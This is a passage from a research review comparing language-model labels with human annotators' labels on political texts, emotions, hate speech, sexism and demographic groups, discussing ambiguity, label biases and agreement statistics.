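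Changing the prompt had a similar effect. The researchers gave seven openly available models 64 versions of each prompt, and six of the models changed their labels more readily on texts that split the coders. Repeating the same prompt ten times was less informative. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of split texts and 11% of unanimous ones, but four of the seven models showed no clear difference between the two groups.

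It is hard to predict which texts coders will disagree on. Of six general features, including rare words, negation and hedging, only length predicted disagreement among the coders. The researchers suspect that disagreement depends on how a particular rule applies to a text. In one parliamentary speech, for example, a minister thanks a colleague for running "such an effective campaign". The meaning is clear, but the codebook doesn't specify whether a routine courtesy counts as emotive language.

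Brown and colleagues, who studied whose judgements model labels resemble, also found that disagreement among people was the best predictor of whether a model would agree with them. This relationship may not hold for every task, since Inoshita and colleagues found that models captured people's emotion labels but not their uncertainty about them.

### What a clearer codebook changed

If vague rules cause much of the disagreement, better rules should reduce it. The researchers tested this on one task, in which three coders read advice that officials gave US leaders during Cold War crises and decided whether each text was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. At first, their alpha was only about 0.27. One of the researchers then wrote a fuller codebook with clearer definitions, example texts and guidance on mixed cases. When the coders labelled the same texts again,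 alpha rose to 0.64.

With the new codebook, several recent models reached agreement of between 0.54 and 0.64 with the coders. The two weakest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than with the old codebook, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to follow.

The rise in human agreement probably overstates the codebook's effect, since the coders had seen the texts before and one of them had written the new rules. The crowd workers are a cleaner test, because the researchers randomly assigned them to the old or the new version. Workers using the new version agreed more with each other (Gini impurity was 0.29, compared with 0.42 for the old version). Their agreement with the three coders was only slightly higher, at 66% compared with 60%, and that difference could be chance with 10 workers on one version and 12 on the other.

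The new rules made people more consistent, at least on this task. A fuller codebook can do this by clearing up confusion or by requiring everyone to use one of several reasonable standards. Detailed guidelines also raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment, but that doesn't show that the people who gave their own views there were confused.

### Should a human label take priority?

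Nakamura and colleagues argue that, because nobody can directly observe the true label of a political text, comparing a model with one set of human labels can't separate model errors from human errors or ambiguity. But if the model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, and its disagreements are on the texts that people also disagree about, ambiguity is a more natural explanation than a fault in the model. They conclude that label quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders once a model is capable enough.

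Xu and colleagues offer some support from education research. Their method splits a model's errors into those due to the task and those due to the model, and they applied it to four tasks, including rating the grammar of learners' sentences. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on every task, and nearly all of the improvement was in errors due to the model. Errors due to the task changed by less than one percentage point.

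The formula produces much of this stability, so it is weaker evidence than it seems of a floor that better models can't get below. Suppose people make errors on 20% of texts and a model's error rate falls from 30% to 20%. The method attributes 12 points of error to the task before the improvement and 10 after it, so 8 of the 10 points gained come from the model's part. The same would happen even if the better model had corrected errors on the most ambiguous texts. Xu and colleagues also found that agreement among people didn't consistently predict how well models did across the four tasks. This fits poorly with the pattern in political texts, although four tasks are very few.

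### How equal agreement can hide a lean

A more serious problem for the argument is that agreement rates don't show the direction in which labels differ. Suppose people and a model label 100 comments, and they all call the same 30 toxic and another 30 harmless. The remaining 40 are ambiguous. Each person calls half of these toxic, effectively at random, while the model calls all 40 toxic.

| | Two people | The model and a person |
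|---|---|---|
| Comments with the same label | 80 | 80 |
| Disagreements on ambiguous comments | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Alpha | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Comments that each labels toxic | 50 and 50 | 70 and 50 |

The model passes both tests because it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, and disagrees with them only on comments that also divide people. But it labels 40% more comments as toxic than any of the annotators does. A researcher who used its labels to estimate how much of a forum is toxic would get 70% instead of 50%, and labelling more comments wouldn't fix the error.

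The Gini figures don't rule out the possibility that all 13 models lean the same way. A value of 0.250 means that two models give the same label about three times in four, even on texts that split the coders. Some of those texts probably have a clear answer that one coder missed. On others, the models may be resolving a real ambiguity in the same direction.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* has an example of shared difficulty and a lean occurring together.

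In this 2026 study, three people and several models labelled the legal philosophy in court opinions and dissents, choosing one of two sides or "Unknown/Hard to Say". The models were less certain on questions where the people disagreed, as expected under the ambiguity argument. But for most models, the most common mismatch was that the model answered "Unknown/Hard to Say" where a person had picked a side.

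Nakamura and colleagues propose a way to handle ambiguity without deciding who is right. Instead of giving every ambiguous text a label, the researcher calculates the result with all of them counted as "no" and again with all of them counted as "yes". If *A* is 1 for an ambiguous text and 0 otherwise, and *Y* is the label (1 for "yes"), the true share of "yes" texts, θ, lies within these bounds:

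(1/*N*) Σ (1 − *A*)*Y* ≤ θ ≤ (1/*N*) Σ [(1 − *A*)*Y* + *A*]

In the example above, the bounds are 30% and 70%. The people's 50% and the model's 70% both fall within them, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

People don't have to read every text to find the ambiguous ones. They can judge a random sample, use disagreement among models to estimate how ambiguous the rest are, and then correct that estimate using the sample. Without this correction, a text would look clear whenever all the models favoured the same label, even if people found it ambiguous.

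The researchers tried this on 4,525 passages about climate change from UN speeches, to see which countries present it as a security threat. They read 200 passages and judged 24 ambiguous. Even with this small share, choosing different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. The ordinary estimates looked much more precise, but only because they assumed every passage had one correct label.

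### Who the coders were and what they had to judge

The human baseline in this study comes from three people who designed the study, knew its hypotheses and had similar training. They had not practised the tasks, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more with each other. A low human baseline makes it easier for models to look equivalent to people.

In three of the studies, the new coders disagreed with the original coders no more than they disagreed with each other. Three extra tasks used the original, more detailed codebooks. In one, four coders from the original study had labelled sentences from party manifestos as nostalgic or not, and their agreement with each other had an average alpha of 0.56. GPT-5.5 reached an alpha of 0.54 with those coders, and Gemma 3 27B reached 0.57. The result therefore doesn't depend on using three inexperienced coders or codebooks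 that a model helped to write.

These checks don't address the coders' similar backgrounds, since most of the other coders were also political scientists or research staff. A panel like this would be unlikely to reveal differences in how readers of different ages or political views label a text.

The type of task also limits the result. Nearly all the questions are about whether a text meets a written definition, such as whether it concerns taxes or fiscal policy. Few are close to being about how the reader reacts to a text, and the one about emotive language produced no agreement beyond chance. When researchers ask people whether they personally find a comment offensive, they want to measure those people's reactions. Human labels then take priority because they record those reactions, not because they are more accurate, and a better codebook would replace the question instead of clarifying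 it.

### Evaluative language in TED talks

People and models both perform worse on a more interpretive task. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, studied how speakers express opinions in TED talks. Annotators first decided whether a sentence was evaluative. If it was, they chose one or more of three classes: Affect for feelings, Judgement for assessments of people's behaviour or character, and Appreciation for assessments of things. The classes are easy to confuse. For "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose Appreciation and another chose Judgement.

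Twenty-four linguistics students labelled 22 talks after a semester of training, with two students on each talk. A senior researcher labelled 440 of the sentences, and these labels served as the gold standard for three models. The table gives average alpha, with each model compared with the senior researcher:

| | Students with each other | Students plus senior researcher | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
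|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative or not | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Affect | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Judgement | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Appreciation | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

By this measure, the models agreed with the senior researcher more than the students did on all three classes. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, because the second column also includes their disagreements with each other. None of the figures is high, and Imamovic and colleagues conclude that neither the human nor the model labels are reliable enough to train a classifier.

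Judgement was the hardest class for the students, and two of the three models also had their lowest class score there. But the models' errors suggest a bias towards Affect rather than an ambiguity they shared with the students. The models found 84% to 90% of the sentences that the senior researcher had labelled Affect, but only 38% to 54% of those labelled Appreciation and 16% to 22% of those labelled Judgement. They labelled many of the missed sentences Affect. Even models with a higher alpha than the students on Judgement missed about four out of five Judgement sentences.

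The instructions may explain part of this lean. The students worked from written definitions of the three classes, but the winning prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, has none and in places calls Appreciation "appraisal". The gold labels also come from one person, so some of the lean could reflect that person's labelling habits.

Agreement varied a lot by subject as well. The students' agreement on whether a sentence was evaluative was moderate (kappa above 0.50) in education, entertainment, politics and technology, and lowest in history and psychology. When the senior researcher's labels were added, entertainment dropped to near the bottom, which suggests that the two students who labelled it shared a reading that the researcher didn't.

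Agreement on the classes varied by subject in a different way. With the senior researcher included, alpha for Affect was at least 0.83 in business and psychology, while alpha for Judgement reached 0.50 only in art. These differences are weak evidence about the subjects themselves, because different students worked on different subjects, and Imamovic and colleagues note that the choice of students affected the scores. They did not break down the models' results by subject.

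### How much of the gap ambiguity explains

A rough estimate from the political science figures is that most disagreements between models and coders are over texts on which the coders themselves split. When three coders split, any label a model gives must contradict at least one of them. In the more reliable tasks, the coders split on 19% of texts, and the published agreement rates imply that these texts account for about 60% of all model-coder disagreements. In the less reliable tasks, they split on 37% of texts, which account for about three quarters of the disagreements.

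The remaining disagreements are on texts where all three coders agreed. The average model contradicted them on somewhere between 6% and 10% of texts. Some of these disagreements are probably model errors, especially since the average includes the weakest models. Others may be on ambiguous texts where the coders happened to agree.

Even on the split texts, ambiguity explains why there is a disagreement but not which label the model chose. The models sided with the two-coder majority about two thirds of the time, and the other third could be scattered errors or a consistent preference for one label. To find out, researchers have to compare the model's label with the human one in each mismatch, as the TED talk study did when it found the excess of Affect.

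## On which labels and texts do models and people diverge?

Researchers who compare model and human labels one by one find other biases like the excess of Affect in the TED talks. Models overuse "disapproval" for Reddit comments and "hate speech" for English posts, but in one Bengali dataset they missed most of the hateful comments. Whether models overuse or underuse a label depends on the label, the model and probably the instructions.

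### Emotions in Reddit comments

Inoshita and colleagues compared label distributions from people and models on two English datasets. In GoEmotions, three to five people labelled each of 58,011 Reddit comments with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". In EmoBank, people rated 10,062 sentences from 1 to 5 for valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (submissive to dominant).

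The researchers took 2,000 texts from each dataset and collected 40 zero-shot answers per text from four models, for a total of 640,000. On GoEmotions they also tested RoBERTa, a much smaller model fine-tuned (trained further) on that dataset's human labels.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Jensen–Shannon divergence from people | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
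| Disapproval: model share minus human share, in points | +18.2 | +15.6 | +27.0 | +2.0 | – |
| Annoyance: the same | +9.7 | +10.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 | – |
| Neutral: the same | −12.2 | −3.8 | −14.3 | +16.1 | – |
| Correlation between model and human entropy | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Three of the four models overused disapproval and underused neutral, while Qwen overused neutral. Qwen had the lowest divergence, but Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to caution. On EmoBank, Qwen also had the smallest average error, because its ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale. Its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people, and correlated less strongly with human ratings than any other model's did.

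Some of the apparent overuse comes from how the researchers counted answers. They prompted the models to select every emotion that applied. The human shares for each comment total 100%, but the published differences imply that the models' shares total about 157% for GPT, 176% for Claude, 200% for Llama and 112% for Qwen. A model that picks two emotions per comment will seem to overuse most emotions.

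If the models' shares were rescaled to total 100%, Llama would use annoyance slightly less often than people do, instead of slightly more. All three models would still use disapproval more often than people, unless people chose it for more than a fifth of comments, which is unlikely with 28 options. The models would fall further below people in their use of neutral, with Claude's gap growing from 4 points to at least 8.

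Ambiguity explains only part of the divergence. Divergence was highest on comments where no two people shared a label, as the political texts would suggest. But it was still 0.31 to 0.56 on comments where everyone had chosen the same emotion, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Extra labels may account for some of this, since a model that always gives the emotion everyone chose plus one other, in equal shares, has a divergence of 0.31.

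The models' answers also varied only slightly more on comments that divided people, with entropy correlations of about 0.2. These correlations are low partly because the human panels were small, which makes the measure of human disagreement noisy. RoBERTa reached 0.47 on the same comments, which suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation, although it had the advantage of learning from these annotators' labels and may have trained on some of the sampled comments.

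The averages also don't describe a typical batch of Reddit comments, because the sample overrepresents complete agreement and complete disagreement. Each makes up a quarter of the sample, but people agreed completely on 13.6% of the full dataset and disagreed completely on 6.3%.

### Emotions with telltale words

Models agreed with people much more on some emotions than on others. For each emotion, Inoshita and colleagues correlated the share of people who chose it with the share of model answers that included it, across all 2,000 comments. The correlations were 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude and 0.51 to 0.66 for love, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and 0.06 to 0.18 for realization.

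Their explanation is that people usually express gratitude with words such as "thank", whereas readers have to infer approval or realization from context. To test this, they gave each emotion a lexical transparency score, which averages two measures after putting them on the same scale:

- **Embedding similarity** is how close the emotion's name is to the texts that people gave that label, when a language model represents both as lists of numbers.
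- **Lexicon coverage** is the share of those texts that contain at least one word listed for the emotion in a standard emotion dictionary.

Across the 28 labels, the transparency score had a correlation of 0.51 with how well models tracked people. The average model–human correlation was 0.47 for the five most transparent emotions (love, gratitude, remorse, joy and sadness) and 0.19 for the five least transparent labels (neutral, realization, approval, relief and disapproval).

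A correlation of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the variation in ranks unexplained. Most of the score's predictive power came from embedding similarity (0.42), and the correlation for dictionary words alone (0.28) could be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that people agree with each other less about realization than about gratitude, which would lower any model's correlation with them. Dividing model-human agreement by human reliability for each emotion, as normalised cross-kappa does, would help separate the two explanations.

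The contrast is similar in EmoBank, where model ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.49 to 0.67 for valence, but only 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal and dominance. Inoshita and colleagues consider valence the easiest of the three to read from words, although three scales are too few to test that properly.

They also tried to correct the models' distributions using the human labels. The simplest method subtracted each model's average overuse of each emotion. It reduced divergence by about 10% for GPT, 11% for Llama and 5% for Claude, but increased it for Qwen. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from model shares to human shares for each emotion, reduced divergence by 12% to 14% for GPT, Llama and Claude but slightly increased it for Qwen. The lowest divergence after correction was 0.45, well above RoBERTa's 0.30. Consistent overuse of some emotions therefore accounts for a fairly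 small part of the gap, and most of the gap comes from differences in which comments get which emotion.

### Do models confuse respect with disrespect?

Annotators for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus answer ten questions about each comment, on topics including sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation and violence. Their answers feed into one score, which *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes as running from strong counterspeech at the negative end to genocidal speech at the positive end.

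*Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations* (Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2026) compared answers from small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with those of human annotators. The models' answers closely followed the annotators' on insult, humiliation and whether a comment attacks or defends a group. On respect, sentiment and the overall hate speech question, the models' answers were "systematically inverted". Jradi and colleagues describe this as a split between explicit behaviour and evaluation.

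Taken literally, the models' labels rated comments as respectful when people rated them as disrespectful, even though the models could recognise an insult. The order of the answer options suggests a simpler explanation. *Rating the Raters* reproduces the questionnaire and states that higher numbers always mean more hateful. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) lists the categories for the overall question as no, unclear and yes.

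| Question | Order of options in the questionnaire | Order from least to most hateful | Result in Jradi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, humiliation | Strongly disagree to strongly agree | Same | Tracks people |
| Attack or defend | Strongly defending to strongly attacking | Same | Tracks people |
| Sentiment | Strongly negative to strongly positive | Reversed | Inverted |
| Respect | Strongly disrespectful to strongly respectful | Reversed | Inverted |
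| Hate speech | Yes, no, unclear | No, unclear, yes | Inverted |

The three inverted questions are the ones that would flip if someone numbered the models' answers in questionnaire order and compared them with the corpus's numbers. This mismatch should also invert the question about a group's status, whose options run from "strongly inferior" to "strongly superior", so that question offers a further check.

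*Rating the Raters* found no inversion when nine newer models answered the same questions about the corpus's 70 most heavily annotated comments. It compared each model with the median human answer using weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large gaps more than small ones. Of the ten questions, respect (0.92) and sentiment (0.90) had the highest average kappas across the models. Because kappa cannot exceed 1, averages this high are possible only if every model scored above zero on both questions.

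A numbering mismatch seems the more likely explanation, though the older models could have behaved differently. Such a mismatch would not have harmed the other main result in Jradi and colleagues' study. A regression on a model's ten answers explained up to 71% of the variance in the corpus's hate speech score, and a regression can give a negative weight to a question whose numbering is reversed.

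### Broad on hate speech, literal on dehumanisation

Of the ten questions, the nine newer models agreed least with people on the overall hate speech question (average kappa 0.70). The models agreed with each other on it more than people did (alpha 0.86 compared with 0.66), so much of the difference comes from a tendency the models share.

Across the questionnaire, all nine models had a lower threshold than the median person for choosing answers that mark a text as hateful. On the scale described earlier, the models' thresholds ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds, closer to the human median (a correlation of 0.52).

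The models called comments hate speech even more readily than these thresholds predict, but were generally less likely to call them dehumanising, violent or genocidal. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the local language. About 65% of people considered it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. Another described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models considered it violent. 75% of people also considered it a call for mass killing, but only one model did.

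The researchers conclude that models read the severe questions literally and apply "hate speech" to almost any negative language near the name of a group. Their examples come from the comments with the largest gaps, so they don't show how common this pattern is.

A model's threshold for rating a comment hateful can also depend on the group the comment targets. The researchers tested this with nine models on 5,990 comments. All nine gave hateful ratings more readily when the target was Muslims, and most did so when it was Jewish people. The models generally gave them less readily for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the less capable models had lower thresholds, while the more capable ones generally had higher ones.

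*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar excess of hate labels. HateBench is a collection of texts that language models wrote about 34 identity groups, which people labelled as hateful or not. When GPT-5-mini relabelled them, it marked 748 texts as hate that people had marked as non-hate, and 270 as non-hate that people had marked as hate. The published totals imply that it flagged about 18% of the non-hateful texts and missed about 7% of the hateful ones. On 900 new texts that Becker and colleagues labelled by hand, the corresponding counts were 58 and 19.

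Many of these errors involved odd texts. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the original human labels on 29% of texts by OPT, an older model, but on 6% of those by GPT-3.5. Some of the smaller models wrote nonsense, and prompts designed to bypass their safeguards often produced swearing without clear hatred. People rarely write like this, so the error rates may not apply to real posts, though the direction of the errors matches the result for human comments.

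Accuracy varied by group here too. F1 was between 0.75 and 0.78 for texts about Asian, Black and non-binary people, but above 0.95 for texts about Christians and Mormons. F1 doesn't show whether the extra errors were false alarms or misses.

### Bengali comments: the opposite direction

Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, had four models label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments for topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. People labelled 500 of the comments using the same instructions:

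| Comments out of 500 | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Negative | 90 | 231 | 23 | 29 | 19 |
| Positive | 94 | 96 | 31 | 11 | 11 |
| Neutral | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |

On average, the models missed 80% of the comments that people labelled hateful and 75% of those that people labelled sarcastic. Claude was a partial exception because it labelled nearly as many comments sarcastic as people did, but based on the published averages, it could still have missed up to 21 of the 35 that people chose. It also labelled more than twice as many comments negative as people did, while the other three models labelled far fewer.

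The instructions probably contributed to the low counts. Annotators had to choose "No" when unsure about hatefulness or sarcasm, "Neutral" when sentiment was unclear and "Other" when the topic was unclear. Pramanik and colleagues blame these rules for what they call "instruction-induced label collapse". But people followed the same rules and still found 46 hateful comments, so the rules alone can't explain the gap. The models may have been unsure more often, or may have applied the rules at a lower level of doubt. Repeating the experiment without the rules would show how much the rules affected the counts.

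The four models almost never flagged the same comments as sarcastic, so Fleiss's kappa for sarcasm was −0.001. Their labels can still look reliable because all four labelled almost every comment as not sarcastic.

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026), another study of Bengali (Bangla), found weak agreement but doesn't settle the direction of the disagreement. It tested 17 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o1, on 5,000 comments. Three graduate students had labelled each comment as offensive, sexual harassment, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful. For comments about politicians, GPT-4o mini had an F1 and a kappa of about 0.42. Larger models weren't reliably better, and Qwen 2.5 7B was more consistent than several of them.

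These scores count both failures to recognise hatred and confusion between labels. A model could recognise that a comment is hateful but be marked wrong for choosing "harmful" instead of "offensive". The researchers chose overlapping labels on purpose, and scores rose as they removed labels, with the largest rise when they removed "offensive". Low F1 in this study is therefore weak evidence that models fail to notice hatred in Bengali.

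Hasan and colleagues also asked each model for three short reasons for its label. Most models' reasons scored above 94% on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to human reasons, even when the models' labels were often wrong. They conclude that a convincing reason doesn't guarantee a correct label. They caution that such measures tend to give high scores to almost everything, so these scores don't show that the models reasoned as people did.

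### How people and models justify a verdict on sexism

The reasons people and models give for their labels differ in ways that similarity scores miss. In *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025) collected 101 descriptions of possible everyday sexism from online forums, such as a remark about women taking too long to shop. They asked 104 people in the United States to each judge whether five or six of the descriptions were sexist and explain why. Four models each answered three times for every description.

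The researchers sorted the answers by verdict and by whose viewpoint appeared in the reasons. The victim's viewpoint covers harm to the person or group affected. The perpetrator's viewpoint covers the accused person's intentions, behaviour or background, and the decision-maker's covers the respondent's own opinions or experiences. An answer could include several viewpoints or none.

| Share of answers | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
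|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: sexist | 53% | 36% | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| Verdict: not sexist | 38% | 49% | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Verdict: depends, or none given | 9% | 15% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| Mentions the victim's viewpoint | 15% | 26% | 84% | 82% | 95% |
| Mentions the perpetrator's viewpoint | 28% | 35% | 34% | 43% | 41% |
| Mentions the decision-maker's viewpoint | 14% | 38% | 11% | 2% | 4% |

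GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labelled scenarios sexist about as often as people did, but they seldom labelled one not sexist. Where people answered no, these models more often answered that it depended on context or intentions. Of people's yes-or-no answers, 58% were "sexist", compared with 82% to 88% for the three newer models. A study that allowed only yes or no could find a large or small lean towards "sexist", depending on how the models answered the scenarios they would otherwise have labelled "depends".

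The newer models discussed harm to the victim in more than four fifths of their answers, while people did so in about one in seven. This is partly because the models wrote long answers with room for several viewpoints. But the victim's viewpoint also made up a larger share of all the viewpoints mentioned, at about two thirds for the three newer models and 26% for people. The perpetrator's viewpoint made up 26% to 34% for those models and 49% for people.

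The decision-maker's viewpoint needs careful interpretation. People used it to bring in their own experiences. GPT-3 imitated this, at one point describing itself as a mother of three daughters. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in the first person, they often stated that an AI has no personal opinions.

Aoyagui and colleagues discarded 209 of the 516 human answers because they were nonsensical or lacked a verdict or a reason. The people whose answers remained were probably more willing than average to explain themselves. Even they may have considered the victim without writing about it, so the figures show how people and models justify a verdict, which may differ from how they reached it. The researchers collected the models' answers between 2021 and 2024, and current models may answer differently, given the large change between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

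### Which patterns recur

| Task and dataset | Label | Direction in model labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, GoEmotions | Disapproval | Overused by three of four models | +16 to +27 points; Qwen +2 |
| Emotion, GoEmotions | Neutral | Underused by three, overused by Qwen | −4 to −14 points; Qwen +16 |
| Hate speech, Measuring Hate Speech | Hate speech | Overused by all nine models | Lowest kappa of ten questions (0.70) |
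| Hate speech, Measuring Hate Speech | Dehumanising, violent, genocidal | Generally used less than the models' other answers predict | On one comment, 22% of models and 65% of people chose "dehumanising" |
| Hate speech, HateBench | Hate | Overused by GPT-5-mini | 748 extra, 270 missed |
| Hate speech, MultiSoc-4D | Hateful | Underused by all four models | 9 to 26 comments; people 46 |
| Sarcasm, MultiSoc-4D | Sarcastic | Underused by three, Claude close to people | 2 to 12 comments; Claude 33, people 35 |
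| Sentiment, MultiSoc-4D | Neutral | Overused by three, underused by Claude | +26 to +31 points; Claude −29 |
| Subtle sexism | Not sexist | Underused by the three newer models | 9% to 12%; people 38% |

The excess of negative labels recurs in English, across Reddit comments labelled for emotion, human-written posts and machine-written texts. But Qwen3-8B showed little of it on GoEmotions, and in the earlier comparison on HateXplain, Llama 3.1 8B missed four hateful posts for every post it wrongly flagged as hateful.

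Models also do better when a text's wording makes the quality being labelled obvious. They tracked gratitude and valence well but struggled with realization, arousal and Bengali sarcasm. A model that depends on wording could miss unstated hostility and flag swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. The evidence for this pattern is only suggestive, because people may also agree less on the harder labels, and the Bengali instructions favoured "No".

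Models do not consistently overuse or underuse "neutral" compared with human annotators. GPT-5.4-mini underused it for Reddit comments, while ChatGPT overused it for Bengali ones. The prompt for the Reddit comments, which came from GoEmotions, reserved "neutral" for comments that express no specific emotion, whereas the Bengali prompt also offered it for unclear cases. The languages and model versions differed too, so the prompts may not be the cause. Models can also differ from humans in opposite directions when given the same texts and instructions. In the Bengali study, humans labelled 316 comments neutral, while Claude labelled 173 and the other three models labelled at least 446 each. The four models' average of 387 was fairly close to the human count, although no single model was near that average.

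## Whose judgements do model labels resemble?

A model whose labels are close to the average annotator's can still be much closer to some people than to others. Researchers worry that model labels resemble those of majority groups, because these groups probably wrote much of the text that models learn from and often decide the majority votes behind gold labels. In English-language data, model labels tend to be slightly closer to White annotators' labels than to Black annotators'. Differences by gender and education vary by dataset.

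### An early comparison of many groups

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) provided some of the best-known evidence for this worry. The researchers recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves. The volunteers judged the social acceptability of 300 everyday situations or decided whether 300 short texts were hate speech. For each group, the researchers averaged the members' labels on each item and correlated the averages with labels from existing datasets and models, including GPT-4.

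The datasets and models generally came closest to White, college-educated and younger people from English-speaking countries. On social acceptability, for example, GPT-4's labels had a correlation of 0.70 with the averages of White participants and 0.57 with those of Black participants. (The website asked only people in the United States about their ethnicity.)

However, White participants gave about ten labels per situation and Black participants gave one or two. An average of ten labels contains less noise, so a model's labels will correlate with it more strongly. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of *k* labels from α, the agreement between single labels:

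reliability = *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α)

This gives 0.93 for the White averages and 0.63 for the Black averages. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability. If GPT-4 tracked both groups' views equally well, we would therefore expect a correlation of about 0.58 with Black participants (0.70 × √(0.63/0.93)), almost exactly what the researchers found. The same calculation works well for the other large groups:

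| Group | Labels per situation | Alpha within the group | Correlation with GPT-4 | Correlation expected if GPT-4 tracked all groups equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.3 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 (reference) |
| Asian | 3.9 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Black | 1.6 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Latino | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The calculation is rough because it uses average label counts, but it suggests that these gaps mostly reflect how many people from each group took part. On hate speech, GPT-4's correlations with White, Black and Asian participants were nearly equal (0.38, 0.37 and 0.39). Its highest correlation on that task was 0.85, with people in their seventies, but this was based on only 24 labels.

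In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson tested whether GPT-4's safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations matched those of some race and gender groups better than others. Although 112 people from ten such groups had rated every conversation, the researchers concluded that they would need larger datasets to tell.

### The favoured group changes with the dataset

Comparing a model's label with one person's label at a time avoids the problem with averages. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) did this for four tasks in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They used the hate speech texts from NLPositionality, a sample of 2,095 comments by Wikipedia editors, and two parts of the POPQUORN dataset.

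Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens created the POPQUORN dataset in 2023 to study how annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. They recruited people in proportions meant to resemble the US population. In the parts that Brown and colleagues used, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments and 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 emails, both from 1 to 5. Pei and Jurgens used a statistical method to remove annotators who seemed unreliable. This may also have removed some careful annotators with unusual views.

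GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled every text with three differently worded prompts, for a total of 75,223 labels. The researchers then used regression to predict whether a model's label matched a person's label from the person's gender, race and education, the prompt, and the label entropy of the text. The table shows which annotators the models matched more often:

| Dataset | Race | Gender | Education |
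|---|---|---|---|
| NLPositionality, toxicity | Non-White | Women and non-binary people | No college |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | White | Women and non-binary people (GPT-4o mini only) | No college |
| POPQUORN, politeness | White | Women and non-binary people | College |
| Wikipedia, toxicity | Not recorded | Men | No clear difference |

Some of the politeness differences were not statistically significant. Within a dataset, the three models' labels were generally closer to those of the same groups, but those groups changed between datasets. Brown and colleagues conclude that the differences probably come from the texts, the task or the annotators rather than from a general bias in the models.

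The differences were also small. The researchers express them as probabilities of agreeing with one group over another, where 0.50 means no difference, and all fell between 0.46 and 0.55. These are probably regression coefficients converted directly to probabilities. If so, 0.55 means that a model matching 60% of one group's labels would match about 65% of the other's.

Label entropy predicted agreement far better than any demographic trait did. This is partly arithmetic, since no single label can match more than 60% of people when they split 60/40. Entropy would therefore be a strong predictor even if models leaned heavily towards one group. A more useful check is to leave entropy out of the regression. When the researchers did this, the demographic results barely changed.

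### A tilt towards White annotators in POPQUORN

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) also used POPQUORN, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models no demographic profile and measured the difference, in scale points, between each model rating and each person's rating. Their regression included age and occupation, and let the baseline vary by annotator and by text.

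Both models' labels were further from those of Black annotators than from those of White annotators, by 0.19 to 0.22 points on offensiveness and 0.14 to 0.15 points on politeness. Gender made no clear difference. On offensiveness, the distance grew by about 0.01 points per year of age. Given rounding, that is a difference of 0.2 to 0.6 points between a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old, which could be larger than the racial gap. On politeness, the models were also 0.34 to 0.57 points further from people who had not finished high school than from people with more education, but those without a high school education gave only 76 of the 11,151 labels.

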